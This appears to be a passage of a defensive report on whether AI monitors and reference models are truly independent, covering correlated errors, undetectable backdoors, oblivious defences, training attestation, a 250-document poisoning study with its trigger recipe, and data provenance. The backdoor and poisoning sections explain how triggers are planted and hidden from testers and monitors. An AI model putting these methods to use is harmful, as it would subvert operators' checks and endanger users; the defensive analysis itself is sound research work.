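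In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

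Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one poor program caused more than half of all individual failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting did little against the shared mistake. The worst 5 percent of individual programs failed at least 429 times, and the worst 5 percent of triples still failed 419 times.

### Models from different companies

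Trained models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

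More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation $\rho$ between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert $n$ correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

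For these three models, the result is 1.4. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, made more mistakes, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. An operator therefore has to choose between a reference that shares the main model's errors and one that adds many of its own. The reported accuracies and correlations imply roughly the following for a main model that is right 92 percent of the time:

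| Reference system | Answers on which the two disagree | Main model's errors that the comparison catches |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 6% | 40% |
| A typical open-weight model from the study | 35% | 55% |

With the open-weight model, almost nine in ten disagreements would be the reference system's own mistakes.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a monitor that flagged any disagreement would catch most of the majority's errors, but it would also produce many more flags to investigate.

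An operator also can't use how often pairs of models fail together to infer the risk that all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 (5.2 percent), about 2.5 times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 cases. Models that all fail may also give different wrong answers.

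The operator can look for a suitable reference system by testing candidates on questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure that needs no known answers. It compares how well a compression program shrinks two models' texts separately and together. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$, the distance is

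$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy)-\min(C(x),C(y))}{\max(C(x),C(y))}$$

If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together, the distance between them is 50/120, or 0.42. The researchers corrected these distances for the characters each model uses, then compared them with shared errors on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs among 38 models to 0.086 for the most different pairs. The distance can help narrow down the candidates, but even very different models shared more errors than expected by chance.

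All these studies measured accidental errors. They show that models from different companies are not necessarily independent, but they do not show how often one attack would affect two companies' models. To reduce that risk, the operator has to trace where each system's base model, training data, software libraries and hardware came from, because two products with different brands may be versions of the same base model.

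### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A separately built reference system could expose a backdoor in the main model only if the operator re-runs an input that triggers the backdoor. Random checks rarely include such an input, and an attacker can make one practically impossible to find by searching.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, then sells customers advice on how to alter a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model always approves it. The model still meets the bank's accuracy requirement on ordinary applications.

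One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The company builds a signature check into the model. If the small details of an application contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. If one input in $2^{128}$ carries a valid signature by chance, someone testing a billion random inputs a second for a century has about a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of finding one.

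Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who can only query the altered model cannot efficiently find any input on which it differs from the original, as long as nobody can forge the signatures it checks. Even a tester who has seen some of these inputs cannot construct a new one. The method works for any classifier, but someone who inspects the model's parameters might notice the signature check.

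A different construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the parameters and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which converts each input into many waves with random frequencies and fits a simple model to them. The attacker follows this procedure on unmanipulated data but secretly chooses the frequencies so that a particular small change to an input reverses the waves and therefore the model's decision. To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish the chosen frequencies from random ones. This problem is known as Continuous Learning With Errors, and the proof assumes that no efficient program can solve it. The problem is hard if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard.

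Goldwasser and colleagues construct a similar backdoor for neural networks with one hidden layer, assuming that another problem, sparse PCA, is hard. Their proofs for testers with full access cover only these simple kinds of model, so they don't show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model.

Planting a backdoor through false training labels gives the attacker less protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a model trained this way learned the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can learn it by repeating the training. In tests on four language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender first needs examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an attack, so the result does not help an operator who has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

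### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator can sometimes avoid triggering a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that this is possible when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure.

Suppose a model should multiply every input by 3, but an attacker has made it answer 500 when the input is 40. To get the answer for 40 safely, the operator picks a random number, say 17, and runs the model on 57 (40 + 17) and on 17. The answers are 171 and 51, and their difference is 120, the correct answer for 40. The model never receives the input 40. If the operator draws the random number from a wide enough range, either input is very unlikely to be a trigger.

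This works because the true answer for 40 is the difference between the true answers for 57 and 17. No such rule connects the diagnoses of three patients. The method therefore works only for problems whose answers are related by a known rule, although it doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

Other ways of neutralising a backdoor are less certain. The 2022 paper shows that further training may leave signature-based backdoors intact. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but the operator has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows the noise can also design a trigger that survives it.

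### Attesting how a model was trained

The backdoor in random Fourier features depends on the attacker choosing the random numbers used for training. A customer can prevent the attack by supplying those numbers or by having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

The customer then needs evidence that the company used the agreed training program and inputs, which hardware attestation can provide. A chip with a trusted execution environment computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key protected by the hardware. The customer compares this hash with that of the agreed program. If the program also reports hashes of its data, its random numbers and the finished model, the customer can check that the company used the right inputs and delivered the resulting model.

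Attestation identifies the program that ran, but a chip would attest a malicious program the same way as an honest one. It also does not show whether the agreed training data contained poisoned records. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified training suits customers who only buy computing power. If the company also designs the model and the training procedure, the customer has no independent standard to check them against. Mo and colleagues list protecting the full process, from collecting data to using the model, among the remaining work.

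### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker who can't change the training program may still be able to publish web pages that end up in the training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how few such pages an attacker needs. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

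Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably with 100.

The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000. Their share of the data was therefore

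$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016$$

or 0.00016 percent. For the smallest model, which trained on about 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035 percent. The larger model saw more than 20 times as much clean data, but this did not dilute the attack.

A monitor that compares distributions has no realistic chance of noticing such a small share of poisoned documents, and random inspection is hardly better. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset contains 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. An inspector would have to read roughly three million documents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one that is poisoned.

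The experiment tested a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour. It did not show that 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as inserting security flaws into code. The random tokens make the poisoned documents conspicuous, so a filter for nonsense text might remove them. An attacker with a different aim could write poisoned documents in normal prose.

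### Signed records of data origin

Because so few documents are enough, the operator needs to control where data come from rather than rely on their statistics. With signed records, a document's publisher computes its hash and signs it together with the date and source. Anyone who later processes the document adds another signed record. Before training, the operator verifies the signatures and discards any document that no longer matches its hash.

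Checking signatures exposes content that someone has swapped after buying an expired web domain. It doesn't prevent an attacker from writing 250 poisoned documents and signing them all. The signatures would be valid because the documents do come from the attacker.

Signed records help in that case only if the operator also uses them to limit and trace contributions. For example, the operator could admit at most 20 documents from any publisher without a track record, so the attacker would need at least 13 identities. If someone later discovers one poisoned document, the operator can find everything from the same publisher and retrain the model without it. The limit would also restrict honest newcomers with a lot to contribute, and much of the web is unsigned.

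### Staged scenes

A valid signature can also accompany an accurate reading of a staged event. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps displayed a traffic jam on almost empty streets. Each phone reported its position and speed correctly, and the reports agreed because the phones were all in the same cart.

Adding sensors of the same kind does not reveal manipulation that this kind of sensor cannot detect. Suppose that one in 1,000 deliveries to a warehouse is fake and consists of empty boxes that look the same from outside as full ones. If ten cameras show a full pallet, the probability that the delivery is fake is still one in 1,000, and a hundred more cameras would not change it.

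Weighing the pallet provides a different kind of evidence. If 95 percent of fake deliveries and 5 percent of genuine ones fail the weight check, the probability that a delivery which fails is fake is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 percent. If the delivery also fails a separate check of equal accuracy, such as a call to the sender, the probability rises to about 27 percent, which would justify opening the boxes.

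An attacker who expects the weight check can fill the boxes with sand. The operator should choose evidence that would be difficult to fake at the same time as the original scene, and vary the checks so that the attacker cannot prepare for all of them. If someone had heated the air around the thermometer at the Paris airport, a second thermometer in the same housing would have recorded the same temperature jump. A thermometer a few hundred metres away might not have, and people at the scene could have seen anyone standing beside the station.

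### Official guidance and what the measures cost

*AI Data Security*, the official guidance from May 2025, concentrates on protecting data once an organisation obtains them. It recommends using reliable sources, recording where data came from, checking hashes during storage and transport, and signing every authorised revision. It also recommends processing data on trusted infrastructure and restricting who can access the data.

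For large web datasets, the guidance recommends that the publisher provide a hash for each item, so that users can check whether it has changed since the publisher collected it. It also advises organisations to consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate would not cover the 250 documents until someone had discovered them. None of these measures would reveal a staged scene, because the data would be genuine.

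Computing the hashes takes little time. At about four bytes per token, the largest dataset in the poisoning study is roughly 1 terabyte. A processor that hashes 500 megabytes per second would finish in about 35 minutes, and the hashes would take up around 8 gigabytes. Persuading millions of publishers to sign their documents and protect their keys would take far more work.

The operator may also want to store the records on a blockchain, where nobody inside the organisation can change them. Wang's system uses a low-cost network, where recording a payment approval costs under a cent, rising to as much as 10 cents when the network is busy. Ethereum's main network would charge about $56. Wang's system handles around 200 approvals a minute. A large dataset needs only one entry, for its Merkle root, so the cost per document is negligible.

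Hardware attestation adds the running cost of protected mode, about 20 percent on the Nvidia chips discussed earlier.

Building a separate reference system usually costs more than testing existing models for shared errors. According to Shape of Code, producing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as producing one, though AI coding agents have made each version much cheaper. Chen spent about $270 on the reported experiments, which tested up to 67 existing models. An operator who wants the test to reflect its own work also has to pay people to prepare questions with trusted answers.

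Getting independent evidence about the world may take anything from a phone call to a site visit. An operator can limit this work by reserving such checks for decisions where someone would gain from staging a scene. A weather service cannot send a technician to every station each day, but it could send one whenever a large bet or an evacuation depends on a single reading.
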